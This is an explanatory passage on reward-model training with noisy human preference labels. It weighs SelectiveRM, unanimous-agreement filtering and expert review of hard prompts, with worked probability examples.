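Pan and colleagues designed their method, SelectiveRM, for noise that depends on the prompt. It matches labelled examples to the model's predictions for similar texts, leaves out a set fraction that match badly, and trains the model on the rest. The method assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores, so it treats a label that disagrees with the scores of similar texts as probably wrong, without estimating how hard the prompt is.

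Pan and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones on several benchmarks. It assumes that a label is wrong if it contradicts the labels of similar responses. This is reasonable for slips, but much less so for hard prompts. A program with a subtle fault looks almost identical to the sound version, so its correct low score would look like an error. The contradicting label is also the correct one when most raters make the same mistake.

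A simpler filter keeps only the pairs on which all raters agree. With three independent raters, it triples the log-odds of every pair. The easy cooking pair goes from 1 to 3 and the hard tax pair from 0.5 to 1.5, so the tax pair's log-odds are still half the cooking pair's. The filter also keeps 41% of the cooking pairs but only 29% of the tax pairs.

There is a decent case for dropping hard examples. A label given at half the scale carries less than a third of the information, so the money may be better spent on clearer pairs. If raters are systematically wrong, no label is also better than a misleading one, because the reward model can't learn a bad rule from examples it isn't trained on.

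But the language model will still have to answer tax questions and write bank software, and the reward model will score those answers using whatever it learned from easier prompts. If raters usually preferred clear, confident recipes, it may reward clear, confident tax advice whether or not the advice is right. The developer has removed human supervision from the prompts where mistakes are hardest for users to notice, and perhaps most expensive.

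Disagreement is more useful for deciding which prompts to send to an expert, but it misses the worst cases, where most raters choose the same wrong answer. If each of three raters has a 70% chance of choosing the wrong answer to the game-show puzzle, all three agree 37% of the time, and 93% of those unanimous votes are wrong. To find such prompts, the developer has to send experts a random sample of the pairs on which everyone agreed.
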